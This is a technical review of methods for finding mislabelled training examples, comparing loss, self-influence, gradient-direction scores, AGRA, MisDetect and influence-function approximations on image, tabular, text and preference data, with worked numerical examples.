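Realistic label noise can weaken both loss and self-influence as detectors. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) points out that human errors often follow features of the input, so a network may learn them without memorising anything. The loss on the mislabelled examples is then low, and so is the error term in self-influence. Such noise could still change which score does better, but it mainly makes detection harder for both.

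The share of wrong labels also affects the results, which makes it harder to compare types of noise. Seedat and colleagues found that detectors generally did much worse when a larger share of examples was altered, but Myrtakis and colleagues found that self-influence did worse when fewer labels were wrong. Self-influence also did much worse when they mislabelled examples from only one class, which made the errors more concentrated but also rarer. Myrtakis and colleagues flagged as many examples as there were errors. When errors are rarer, a larger share of the flagged examples are correctly labelled, even if the ranking's AUROC is no lower. The drop therefore can't be attributed to class-dependent noise alone.

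Finally, the benchmarks differ in what they count as success. Suppose a score ranks a correctly labelled but unusual photograph near the top. In H-CAT's test for atypical images, this is a success. In Mercier and colleagues' test, the photograph takes up one of a limited number of inspections without revealing an error. In George and colleagues' test, it is removed from the training data, which can harm the final classifier. Their detectors tended to remove more examples from minority classes than from majority ones.

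Finding more errors does not guarantee a better classifier either. Loss found the most errors in the synthetic series, but Mercier and colleagues concluded that deleting the suspected examples worked no better than keeping them. Having a person correct the labels was more useful because it fixed the errors without discarding data.

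## Can gradients tell a hard example from a wrong one?

Most scores in those benchmarks depend on the size of a loss or a gradient. A gradient also has a direction, so two examples with gradients of the same size can move a model in opposite directions. Several detectors use the direction to separate wrong labels from correct ones that are only hard to learn. This works for some hard examples, but a correct example that conflicts with the rest of the data can still look mislabelled.

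### Why self-influence is not enough

Self-influence alone can't reliably separate rare correct examples from wrong ones. Both can score high because little else in the data supports them, as with the farmhouse and the mistyped mansion discussed earlier.

A detector can do well on tests with deliberately corrupted labels and still confuse hard examples with wrong ones. *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions* (2026) randomly corrupted 10% of the training labels for a model that rates videos on five dimensions. Self-influence detected the corrupted labels with an AUROC above 0.95 on every dimension, but the paper warns that difficult correct examples may also score high. If 1,000 of 10,000 labels were wrong, an AUROC of 0.95 would still allow as many as 450 rare correct examples to rank above every wrong label.

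Deleting those 450 examples could hurt a classifier's accuracy. George and colleagues credit such "exceptions" with the last few percentage points of accuracy in the best classifiers.

### Helping or harming other examples

Unlike self-influence, cross-influence can be positive or negative, so it can show whether training on an example helps or harms the others. The simplest estimate is the gradient product that TracIn uses. After a training step of size $\eta$ on an example with gradient $g$, the average loss on a set of trusted examples with average gradient $v$ changes by about

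$$-\eta\; g\cdot v.$$

A positive product means that the step lowers the trusted loss, and a negative product means that it raises it.

The table shows three training examples for a model with two parameters and a trusted gradient of $v = (1, 0)$. It also shows the effect of a step of size 0.1 on each.

| Example | Gradient | Squared length | Product with $v$ | Change in trusted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
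| Wrong label | (−3, 1) | 10 | −3 | +0.3 |
| Hard, correct label | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Rare, correct label | (−1, 3) | 10 | −1 | +0.1 |

Self-influence at a single checkpoint is proportional to the squared length of the gradient, so it can't separate the three examples. The sign of the product separates the wrong label from the hard example, but it also flags the rare one. The rare example mainly moves the second parameter, which has no effect on the average trusted loss, so a small conflict over the first parameter decides the sign. Ranking by the product is safer than deleting every example with a negative product, because the ranking puts the wrong label first.

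The result also depends on which examples are in the trusted set. If a share $f$ of the trusted examples had the same gradient as the rare one, the average would be $(1-2f,\ 3f)$ and its product with the rare example would be $11f - 1$, so the rare example would pass if $f$ were above $1/11$. At $f = 1/4$, the products would be −0.75 for the wrong label, 2.75 for the hard example and 1.75 for the rare one. However, rare examples are the ones that a small trusted set is most likely to lack.

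### Influence on a validation set

The most direct way to use the sign is to train a model on the suspect data, compute the average gradient on a validation set, and take its dot product with the gradient of each training example. The examples with the most negative products are the suspects. Yang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, recommend doing this once, with the final model. They leave out the inverse Hessian that Koh and Liang's formula puts between the two gradients, arguing that it is unstable in deep networks and that the dot product alone is usually enough to tell helpful examples from harmful ones. They warn that the method can fail in a poorly trained network, where the validation gradient is noisy.

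The method can work very well when errors are concentrated. In an experiment where some handwritten 9s were labelled "4", Jørgensen and colleagues listed the training images that most affected one misclassified test image. The ten most harmful all had flipped labels, and the ten most helpful were all correctly labelled 9s.

Yang, Yue and colleagues also compared scores based on gradient direction with scores based on gradient length. They trained ResNet-34 networks on data with human labelling errors, removed the 5% of examples that each score ranked as most suspect, and retrained. The table gives test accuracy.

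| Score | CIFAR-10, 9% wrong | CIFAR-10, 17% wrong | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100, 40% wrong | Animal-10N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 91.6% | 90.3% | 85.7% | 56.4% | 80.5% |
| Product with validation gradient | 92.4% | 90.8% | 86.3% | 60.6% | 81.2% |
| Squared gradient length | 92.0% | 90.4% | 86.0% | 62.0% | 81.8% |
| Products summed over checkpoints | 90.5% | 88.1% | 85.2% | 56.5% | 80.1% |

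Direction was slightly better on the three versions of CIFAR-10, and length was better on the other two datasets. Knowing whether an example helps or harms the validation set therefore gave no consistent advantage.

Summing the products over checkpoints did worse than removing nothing on four of the five datasets. Yang, Yue and colleagues think that conflicting influences from different stages of training cancel. For instance, an example with a product of 2 early in training and −2 later has a sum of zero. This cancellation can't happen when self-influence or loss is summed over training, because squared lengths and losses are never negative.

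In *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*, Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested their estimator, Diff-In, which adds up how an example's influence changes from one training step to the next. They randomly changed 20% of the labels in three image datasets, ranked the examples by influence, and counted the errors in the top 20%. Ranking by self-influence found 91.4% of the errors in CIFAR-100, 88.2% in Tiny-ImageNet and 53.6% in ImageNet. Ranking by influence on validation loss, computed with the same estimator, found 84.3%, 87.9% and 47.2%. Random changes probably favour self-influence, because they usually give an example a label that nothing in the image supports. The test doesn't show how many of the false alarms were hard examples.

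Ordinary loss found only 28.7%, 21.2% and 19.5% of these errors, when random selection would find 20%. Influence functions, which use the final model, were also close to chance on Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. This suggests that the networks had already fitted most of the wrong labels, and that the loss baseline was measured only once, late in training. The comparison did not include loss summed over training, which did very well on CIFAR-100 in Ravikumar and colleagues' tests.

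### Comparing with one class at a time

Averaging over a whole validation set mixes informative comparisons with irrelevant ones. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*, found that the gradients of two examples from different classes are often almost perpendicular, so their product is small and can easily have either sign. For the last layer, the product of two gradients is

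$$\big[(p-y)\cdot(p'-y')\big]\;\big[h(x)\cdot h(x')\big],$$

where $p-y$ is the error in the predicted probabilities and $h(x)$ is the feature vector. If both examples have the same label, the first bracket is never negative, so only the features can make the product negative. If the labels differ and there are at least three classes, either bracket can change the sign.

Suppose a model classifies images as cats, dogs or frogs. For a cat mislabelled "dog", it gives "cat" a probability of 90% and the other two classes 5% each. For a correctly labelled cat and for all trusted images, it gives the true class 80% and the other two 10% each. Suppose also that both cats have a feature product of 1 with trusted cats, 0.3 with trusted dogs and 0.1 with trusted frogs.

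| Compared with | Cat labelled "dog" | Cat labelled "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted cats | −0.27 | 0.06 |
| Trusted dogs | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Trusted frogs | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of the three | −0.06 | 0.02 |
| Lowest of the three | −0.27 | −0.01 |

The true class provides the strongest evidence but is not known in advance, so Nguyen and colleagues compute the average product with each trusted class and use the lowest as the score. This widens the gap between the two cats from 0.08 to 0.26.

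The tests used pretrained language models and four datasets of text and program code, with labels changed at random. One task was to label names in news text as people, places, organisations or miscellaneous. Checking the top 9% of tokens ranked by the ordinary gradient product found about 13,100 wrong labels, while the class-by-class version found about 15,000. Most of the improvement came from organisations and miscellaneous names, where errors are harder to spot.

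The trusted set can be small. Nguyen and colleagues varied it from 10 to 1,000 examples per class and saw no clear trend in precision, perhaps because clean examples of one class have similar gradients. The set may not need to be clean either. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs with 20% of labels wrong, they replaced it with a random sample of the noisy training data. Among the top 20% of examples ranked by the class-by-class version, 64% of the labels were wrong, compared with 34% for the ordinary product.

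Comparing gradients class by class did not improve cosine similarity, which divides the dot product of two gradients by both their lengths and so measures only direction. Nguyen and colleagues point out that mislabelled examples tend to have long gradients, and that dividing by the length discards this information. They suggest dividing only by the length of the trusted example's gradient.

However, the lowest class score doesn't reliably separate rare correct examples from mislabelled ones. Suppose a hairless cat has features like a dog's and the model confidently classifies it as a dog. Its correct label, "cat", conflicts with the trusted dogs as strongly as the same label on a real dog would. Unless the trusted cats include some hairless ones, the score can't distinguish the two cases.

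### AGRA and comparison batches

Sedova, Zellinger and Roth (2023), in *Learning with Noisy Labels by Adaptive Gradient-Based Outlier Removal*, compare each example with other training data, so they need no trusted set. Their method is AGRA, which looked best overall in George and colleagues' benchmark. It filters each batch during training:

1. Draw a comparison batch from the same training data and compute its overall gradient.
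2. Compute the gradient of each example in the batch that is due to update the model.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between each of these gradients and the comparison gradient.
4. Leave out every example with a similarity of zero or less, and update the model on the rest.

If the comparison gradient is the trusted one from the earlier two-parameter example, the similarities are −0.95 for the wrong label, 0.32 for the hard example and −0.32 for the rare one. AGRA would leave out the wrong label and the rare but correct one, but only for that update. Sedova and colleagues have AGRA decide again at each update because a wrong label can be useful early in training. For example, a review that calls a film "by no means great" but is wrongly labelled positive can still teach an untrained model that "great" is a positive word.

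If one class is much smaller than the others, the comparison batch may contain almost none of its examples. AGRA can correct for this by drawing examples from small classes more often. On a set of text messages, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on the spam class, from 79.0 to 87.7. On YouTube comments, where the two classes are similar in size, it made almost no difference.

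Sedova and colleagues trained logistic regression on seven datasets. The table reports accuracy or F1, depending on the dataset, for the six with known error rates.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | No filtering | Confident learning | AGRA | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube comments | 19% | 87.4 | 91.3 | 93.9 | 94.8 |
| Text messages | 32% | 71.7 | 80.6 | 87.7 | 95.4 |
| Questions (TREC) | 48% | 58.7 | 60.9 | 63.6 | 89.5 |
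| Yorùbá news topics | 42% | 44.6 | 43.8 | 46.9 | 57.3 |
| Hausa news topics | 51% | 39.7 | 40.3 | 46.2 | 78.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 82.4 | 83.3 | 83.6 | 83.6 |

AGRA improved on unfiltered training every time, although other methods did better on the Yorùbá and Hausa texts. The comparison did not include a plain loss baseline.

AGRA can improve a classifier without correctly identifying the mislabelled examples. When Sedova and colleagues checked its decisions on the YouTube comments, they found that in many batches it kept many wrong labels and removed many correct ones. In some cases, it made more wrong decisions than right ones. They conclude that an example's usefulness at a given stage of training is different from the correctness of its label.

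The comparison gradient may cause some of these mistakes. In the earlier example of 100 cat photographs, 20 of them labelled "dog", the average gradient on the features all cats share is zero when the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.8. When the probability is below 0.8, comparing gradients on those features removes the wrong labels. When it is above 0.8, the average gradient points the other way, so the same rule removes the correct labels.

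AGRA can fail even when most labels are correct, because mislabelled examples can have much longer gradients than correctly labelled ones. Suppose the comparison batch mixes ordinary examples with gradient (1, 0) and mislabelled examples with gradient (−3, 1). Once more than about 23% of the batch is mislabelled, a mislabelled example's gradient has positive similarity with the batch's average gradient, so AGRA keeps the example.

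### Looking for outliers among the gradients

Another approach is to look for unusual gradients without comparing them with a trusted direction. In *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024) train a model on all the data, compute the gradient of each training example, and run an outlier detector on these gradients. They then remove a fixed number of outliers and retrain. Their main detector is an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random values of random coordinates. An unusual gradient ends up alone after fewer splits than a typical one. They also tried removing the examples with the longest gradients, which ignores direction.

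The method assumes that most training examples help the model and that the harmful ones are a small, unusual minority, but rare correct examples can be unusual too. In the two-parameter example, the squared distance from the typical gradient (1, 0) is 17 for the wrong label, 13 for the rare correct example and 9 for the hard one. The gradient products rank the three examples in the same order because all three gradients have the same length.

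Chhabra and colleagues first used an artificial dataset of 250 points in two interlocking half-moons, 20 of them mislabelled. They report detection accuracies of 96% for the isolation forest and 98% for gradient length, but only 82% for seven of the nine competing methods. One of the seven was self-confidence, which ranks examples by the probability of the recorded label and so in the same order as loss. These figures are hard to take as evidence against loss, because flagging nothing would be 92% accurate, and a method that flagged 25 points and missed all 20 errors would be exactly 82% accurate. The competing methods may therefore have been set up incorrectly. Gradient length was also slightly more accurate than the isolation forest, so the test gives no evidence that gradient direction helps.

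The results on Wei and colleagues' relabelled CIFAR images are more informative. Chhabra and colleagues removed 5% of the training data and retrained a ResNet-34. On the three versions of CIFAR-10, the isolation forest and self-confidence gave test accuracies within about 0.1 percentage points of each other. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 0.5 points higher with the isolation forest. Removing the examples with the longest gradients, by the usual measure of length, beat the isolation forest on three of the four datasets.

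### Four influence signals under one estimator

Myrtakis and colleagues used TracIn throughout their comparison, which separates the choice of signal from the choice of influence estimator. They tested self-influence and three ways of combining a training example's effects on trusted validation data: a plain sum, an average that ignores the signs, and the lowest of the per-class totals, which is Nguyen and colleagues' method.

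The table gives a made-up illustration with two validation cats and two validation dogs. A positive number means that the training example helps.

| | Cat labelled "dog" | Ordinary cat |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on the two cats | −3, −1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Effects on the two dogs | 2, 2 | 0.1, −0.1 |
| Sum | 0 | 1 |
| Average ignoring signs | 2 | 0.3 |
| Lowest class total | −4 | 0 |

The mislabelled cat's effects cancel in the sum but not in the other two signals.

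The lowest class total used trusted data but still did not beat self-influence when 10% of the labels were flipped at random. All the signals generally worked better on pretrained image networks than on networks trained from scratch on tabular data.

Cancellation may not fully explain why the plain sum did worst of the four. Myrtakis and colleagues say they rank examples from highest to lowest on every signal, but in their notation a harmful example has a negative score. Taken literally, this would put the most helpful examples at the top of the list for both the plain sum and the lowest class total. Nguyen and colleagues start from the lowest scores instead.

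In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) propose replacing the sum of effects with a sum of ranks, which prevents one very large effect from hiding several small ones. Suppose training example A has effects of 10, −1, −1 and −1 on four validation examples, B has an effect of 1 on each, and C has none. The sums are 7, 4 and 0, so A looks the most helpful, even though it harms three of the four. If we instead rank the three training examples from 1 (least helpful) to 3 (most helpful) for each validation example, A's ranks add up to 6, C's to 7 and B's to 11, so A becomes the most suspect. Vitel and Chhabra found that ranks and a related voting method often worked better than averages for filtering noisy text data.

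Myrtakis and colleagues also tested whether the four signals could find unusual inputs (anomalies). In one test, they added images from a different dataset, such as clothing among handwritten digits, and gave them one of the existing labels. None of the signals found these images, and the network learned to assign them the given label with 100% accuracy. A shoe labelled "7" is clearly mislabelled, but similar images that share a wrong label reinforce it during training, much like the errors that the "pleasant" rule makes. The signals also missed images with altered brightness or added stripes, but this matters less for label checking because the labels on those images were still correct.

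The remaining anomalies were the correctly labelled examples from tabular classes that Myrtakis and colleagues had made rare. When summed over training, self-influence and the average ignoring signs flagged these examples on Epsilon, which has two classes, but missed nearly all of them on the two datasets with more classes. The comparison did not include a ranking by final loss, but the networks misclassified almost all of these rare examples, so such a ranking might well have raised more false alarms there than self-influence did.

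## What do influence scores cost, and do they work on language models?

Training already computes the loss on every example, but influence scores require extra computation. This computation is minor for a spam filter but enormous for a large language model, so researchers have to approximate the scores heavily there. The results have been mixed, and several of the tests did not compare influence with loss.

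### The cost of each score

A forward pass runs an example through the network and gives its loss. A backward pass then computes the gradient and takes roughly twice as long, so computing a gradient takes about three times as long as computing a loss alone.

Computing an example's loss from a saved model takes one forward pass. TracIn needs a gradient for every example at every checkpoint, so with nine checkpoints it takes about as much compute as 27 forward passes per example. Using only the last layer reduces this to nine, because that layer's gradient depends only on the predictions and the feature vector, which a forward pass already provides. Averaging the loss over the same nine checkpoints would also take nine forward passes per example.

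Influence functions also need the inverse Hessian. With $n$ examples and $p$ parameters, computing it exactly takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations, the first term for building the matrix and the second for inverting it. Koh and Liang's digit classifier had 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian fits in a quarter of a gigabyte. Min, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with eight billion parameters using LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the weights (*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, 2025). Even that addition had 42 million parameters, and its Hessian would take up about 7,000 terabytes.

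### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

The influence formula only uses the inverse Hessian multiplied by a gradient $g$, so it is enough to find the vector $x$ that solves $(H+\lambda I)\,x = g$, where $\lambda$ is the damping. The method of conjugate gradients finds it by minimising

$$\tfrac12\, x^\top (H+\lambda I)\,x - g^\top x,$$

which is lowest at the solution. Each step multiplies the Hessian by a vector, which costs about as much as two gradients and does not require storing the matrix. Stopping after a few dozen steps gives an approximate answer. The damping also shrinks the answer most in directions with little curvature, where a single unusual example can move the model furthest.

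*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) used conjugate gradients to compute influence scores over 1.2 million LoRA parameters. It estimated the curvature matrix from a new batch of 20 training examples at each step. This saves computation, but conjugate gradients relies on the matrix staying the same from step to step, so changing the batch adds error.

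The compute needed depends heavily on the influence score. Suppose each solution takes 50 steps with batches of 20, or about 6,000 units, where one unit is the compute needed to calculate one example's loss. Ranking 8,500 training examples by their average effect on a validation set takes only one solution, because the average validation gradient is a single vector. Computing a gradient for each training example brings the total to about 31,500 units, less than four times the compute needed for the losses. Self-influence needs a separate solution for every training example, which takes 51 million units, or 6,000 times the compute needed for the losses.

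Stochastic estimation replaces the solver with a simple update. It starts from $x = g$ and repeats

$$x \leftarrow g + x - H_b\,x,$$

where $H_b$ is the curvature on a small random batch. With one parameter, a curvature of 0.5 and $g = 1$, the estimate goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching the correct value of 2. With a curvature of 0.01, it has only reached about 64 after 100 steps, when the correct value is 100. The updates are cheap but noisy, they converge slowly where curvature is low, and they can diverge where it is high.

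DataInf, which Min and colleagues used, needs no repeated steps. It treats the Hessian as an average of one simple matrix per training example, inverts each matrix with a formula, and averages the inverses. But this gives a different result from inverting the average. If two examples contribute curvatures of 0 and 2 and the damping is 0.1, the correct inverse is 0.91, but DataInf gives 5.24. Vitel and Chhabra note that the error is smaller with fewer parameters, which makes the method suitable for LoRA.

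Other shortcuts make the gradients smaller. Using only the last layer greatly reduces $p$ but discards any information about an example from the earlier layers. After their weak results on chest X-rays, Jørgensen and colleagues suggest including more layers in the Hessian.

Random projection keeps more layers but compresses each gradient. Min and colleagues shuffled the gradient's entries, applied a random projection and added up the results in equal-sized bins. This reduced each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, so the gradients of 15,000 training examples took up about 4 gigabytes instead of 2.4 terabytes. Calculating influence was 2.5 times as fast as with earlier methods. Compression typically changes the dot product of two gradients by about 0.4% of the product of their lengths, which is negligible when the gradients are similar but can change the dot product's sign when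 they are almost perpendicular.

Dropping a random part of each gradient is simpler still. In tests on the language model RoBERTa in *Toward Efficient Influence Function*, this method detected flipped labels about as well as random projection and principal component analysis, and sometimes better.

The approximation that needs the least compute replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, leaving only the product of two gradients. This removes the correction for leverage, so a feature that appears in thousands of examples counts as much as one that appears in a single example.

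### Loss on a sequence of words

In classification, each example has one label and one loss. A model that generates text instead predicts an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. If the answer has tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$ and follows a prompt $x$, its total loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Dividing the total loss $L$ by the number of tokens $T$ gives the mean loss per token, and perplexity is $e^{L/T}$. Mean loss and perplexity always give the same ranking, but total loss can give a very different one. The table compares three hypothetical answers, in which every token has a loss of 0.1 unless stated otherwise.

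| Answer | Total loss | Mean loss | Highest token loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 5 tokens, one a rare name with a loss of 3 | 3.4 | 0.68 | 3.0 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens, one a false word with a loss of 8 | 17.9 | 0.18 | 8.0 |
| Correct, 400 tokens | 40.0 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

Total loss ranks the longest answer as most suspect, although it contains no errors. Mean loss ranks the shortest answer first, because it averages the loss on the second answer's false word with the losses on 99 other tokens. Only the highest token loss ranks the wrong answer first, and it would fail if the model gave the rare name a probability of 0.0001, a loss of 9.2.

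A false statement may also raise the loss on very few tokens. If an answer wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital, the model may give "Syd" a low probability, but "ney" is then easy to predict, and so is any later sentence consistent with the mistake. A correct answer in unusual wording, however, can have a high loss throughout, because a question usually has many acceptable answers and the dataset contains only one of them.

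Answer length distorts influence scores too. The gradient of the total loss is the sum of the gradients for the individual tokens. If an answer has $T$ tokens whose gradients are roughly perpendicular and each have norm $a$, the squared norm of the sum is about $Ta^2$. For the mean loss, it is about $a^2/T$. Self-influence based on the squared gradient norm would therefore be about 100 times as high for a 500-token answer as for a 5-token one using the total loss, but about one hundredth as high using the mean, so averaging over tokens reverses the bias without removing it.

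The model gives rare words low probabilities, which raises the loss and enlarges the gradient. Influence functions can amplify this effect, as in the spam experiment, because few other examples constrain the weights for a rare word. Scores that use only the word-embedding layer, which stores a vector for every token, can miss similarities in meaning. For example, one version of TracIn that Vitel and Chhabra tested compares gradients only for tokens that the training and validation texts share, so two texts with the same meaning but different words may appear unrelated.

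### Flipped labels in GLUE

The most detailed of these tests uses classification, which avoids the problem of sequences. In their November 2025 study, Vitel and Chhabra took eight tasks from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark that includes judging whether a review is positive and whether two questions mean the same thing. They flipped 20% of the training labels and fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion) and Mistral 7B on up to 4,500 examples per task. For each task, they kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and scored every training example by its influence on 500 validation examples. They then removed the 30% that looked most harmful, retrained the model and measured its test accuracy. They repeated everything with ten random seeds.

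Vitel and Chhabra wanted to know which layers to use for influence scores. In 2022, Yeh and colleagues had recommended the word-embedding layer because training gradients cancel less there than in other layers. Vitel and Chhabra found that the amount of cancellation had little or no correlation with accuracy after filtering. The best layers were mostly in the first half of Mistral, around the middle of Qwen and towards the end of RoBERTa. The classification head, which is the last layer, was usually among the worst when they averaged the scores.

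How they combined the scores mattered even more. The usual method averages influence over all layers and validation examples, which lets harmful and helpful effects cancel. For each layer and each validation example that the model classifies correctly, their voting method gives 30 votes to the training example with the most harmful influence, 29 to the next, and so on down to zero. Votes are never negative, so a helpful effect can't cancel a harmful one.

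The table gives Mistral's test accuracy with TracIn, averaged over the eight tasks. Removing 30% of the examples at random gave 73.6%. Removing every example with a flipped label, plus enough correctly labelled ones to reach 30%, gave 81.9%.

| Layers used | Average influence | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| First eight attention layers | 75.2% | 78.6% |
| Classification head | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| All layers | 70.2% | 78.3% |

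When its scores were averaged, TracIn did worse than random removal unless it used the right layers, but when they were combined by voting, it did much better than random removal whichever of these layers it used. Influence scores may therefore do poorly on a language model because of how they were combined. *Do influence functions work on large language models?* (2025), which Vitel and Chhabra cite, found that several influence methods did poorly at tasks such as identifying harmful training data, but it averaged the scores over all layers.

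Voting did not solve the problem on Llama, where no combination of layers and method clearly beat random removal. The examples ranked most helpful and those ranked most harmful both included many flipped labels. In a follow-up, Vitel and Chhabra used only the parts of two layers that had found the most flipped labels, and some versions beat random removal. But choosing those layers requires already knowing which labels are wrong.

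Retraining a model to evaluate each score takes a lot of compute, so Vitel and Chhabra also propose a measure that takes less, the Noise Detection Rate. This is the share of all flipped labels that fall among the 30% of examples a score would remove, which is the same as recall at a 30% inspection budget. A random ranking would get 30%. With averaged influence, the rate's correlation with final accuracy was between 0.4 and 0.7. With voting, it was 0.8 to 0.9 for most methods on Mistral but no higher than 0.6 on Llama.

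The comparison did not include training loss. Training loss would probably have been a strong baseline, since the labels were flipped at random and the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss usually comes before a model has memorised most wrong labels. It would also have needed far less computation. On an 80-gigabyte graphics processor, calculating influence with Mistral's word embeddings took 20 batches, even after the researchers removed every token that did not appear in the data.

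Vitel and Chhabra also tested whether each score, when used on models that generate text, linked a test example to training examples from the same category, such as the same kind of grammar exercise. They did not test how well the scores found errors in those models' training data.

### Human preference data

Influence may be more useful for finding errors in preference data, where people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$, and then train a chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The reward model's loss on one comparison is

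$$\ell = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If someone recorded the choice the wrong way round, the loss is 2.13. Each comparison is a two-class problem with one loss, so loss would be an easy baseline to include.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias trained a one-billion-parameter Llama reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, scored the pairs by their average influence on 100 validation pairs, and removed the most harmful ones. Removing 10% raised test accuracy by at most 1.5%, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs. To save computation, they left out the texts being summarised, so the model's scores could not reflect whether a summary was accurate.

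Plain gradient products, tested alongside influence functions, were no better than random removal at picking out harmful pairs, which suggests that the Hessian helps. However, both methods ranked largely the same pairs as worst, so it is odd that removing those pairs had different effects. The gradient products were better at finding helpful pairs. Removing the 30% they ranked as most helpful reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the 30% that influence functions ranked as most helpful left it at about 56%.

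Min and colleagues got clearer results from a more targeted test. They took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. In a separate experiment, they flipped 4.17% to favour sycophantic answers, which flatter the user or agree too readily. They fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on each version and measured each comparison's influence on a validation set without the bias. For length, this set contained 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred answer was helpful and short. Influence scores identified the flipped labels better than every baseline, including GPT-4o and methods that look for outliers.

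Cross-influence has an advantage over loss here. A reward model can learn a consistent preference for long answers, so the loss on the biased labels may become low. The validation set provides outside evidence that the preference is wrong. But if the short answer is always better in the validation set, a correct label that favours the longer answer may also look harmful.

Min and colleagues then applied their method to the original, unflipped data. Human reviewers judged 47 of 100 flagged comparisons to be mislabelled, so about half of the flags were false alarms.

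### MisDetect

Loss and influence can also work together, with loss choosing a small group of suspects and influence checking only those. Deng, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *MisDetect*, built a detector this way for images and tables. It uses the loss early in training, before the model has memorised the wrong labels, and works in rounds:

1. Train the model for three epochs and compute every example's loss.
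2. Put examples with a loss more than one standard deviation above the mean in a "dirty pool", and add those more than one standard deviation below it to a "clean pool".
3. Train a model on the clean pool and estimate how far adding each example from the dirty pool would move its parameters.
4. Label the examples with the largest estimated effects as wrong, remove them from the training data and start the next round.

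The number of examples MisDetect removes in each round depends on a rough estimate of the noise rate. If an estimated 10% to 30% of the labels are wrong, it removes 4% of the dataset per round, or 20% over five rounds.

Unlike ordinary self-influence, the influence check uses a model that has not trained on the example being checked. The model therefore hasn't learned to fit that example's label, which would make a wrong label harder to detect. When Deng and colleagues used the standard approach, with a model trained on all the data, detection was worse on all three datasets they tried.

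The cut-off for the clean pool only works while losses are widely spread. If 90% of examples had a loss of 0.1 and the rest had a loss of 3, the cut-off of one standard deviation below the mean would be −0.48, and no example would qualify as clean.

MisDetect stops the rounds when the loss no longer separates the examples well. It divides each loss $\ell_i$ by the sum of all the losses to get a share $q_i$, and then tracks the entropy

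$$-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i.$$

Suppose there are three correct labels and one wrong one. If all four losses are 2, the entropy is 1.39. Once the model has learned the correct labels, the losses might be 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2, and the entropy falls to 0.53. If the model then memorises the wrong label and all four losses fall to 0.05, the entropy returns to 1.39. MisDetect stops after the entropy has risen for three epochs in a row.

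A second model, trained on the removed examples and the clean pool, then classifies the many examples that are still unclassified. Its inputs include each example's features, label and early losses, and the same information about similar examples.

Deng and colleagues tested MisDetect on 15 datasets with 5% to 40% of labels wrong. In 12 of them, they had changed labels at random. The table gives F1 scores for five of these, with a single round of early loss as the simplest baseline.

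| Dataset | Wrong labels | One round of early loss | Confident learning | Co-teaching | MisDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Wine quality | 20% | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Hotel bookings | 30% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Forest cover | 40% | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

MisDetect had the highest F1 score on all 15 datasets, but influence probably explains only a small part of its lead. When Deng and colleagues tested the method's parts on census data with 5% of labels wrong, adding the influence check to repeated rounds of early loss raised F1 by about 3%, and adding the final classifier raised it by another 7.6%. They did not test whether the loss from the clean-pool model, which takes only a forward pass, could replace the influence check. They also did not compare MisDetect with loss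 averaged over training.
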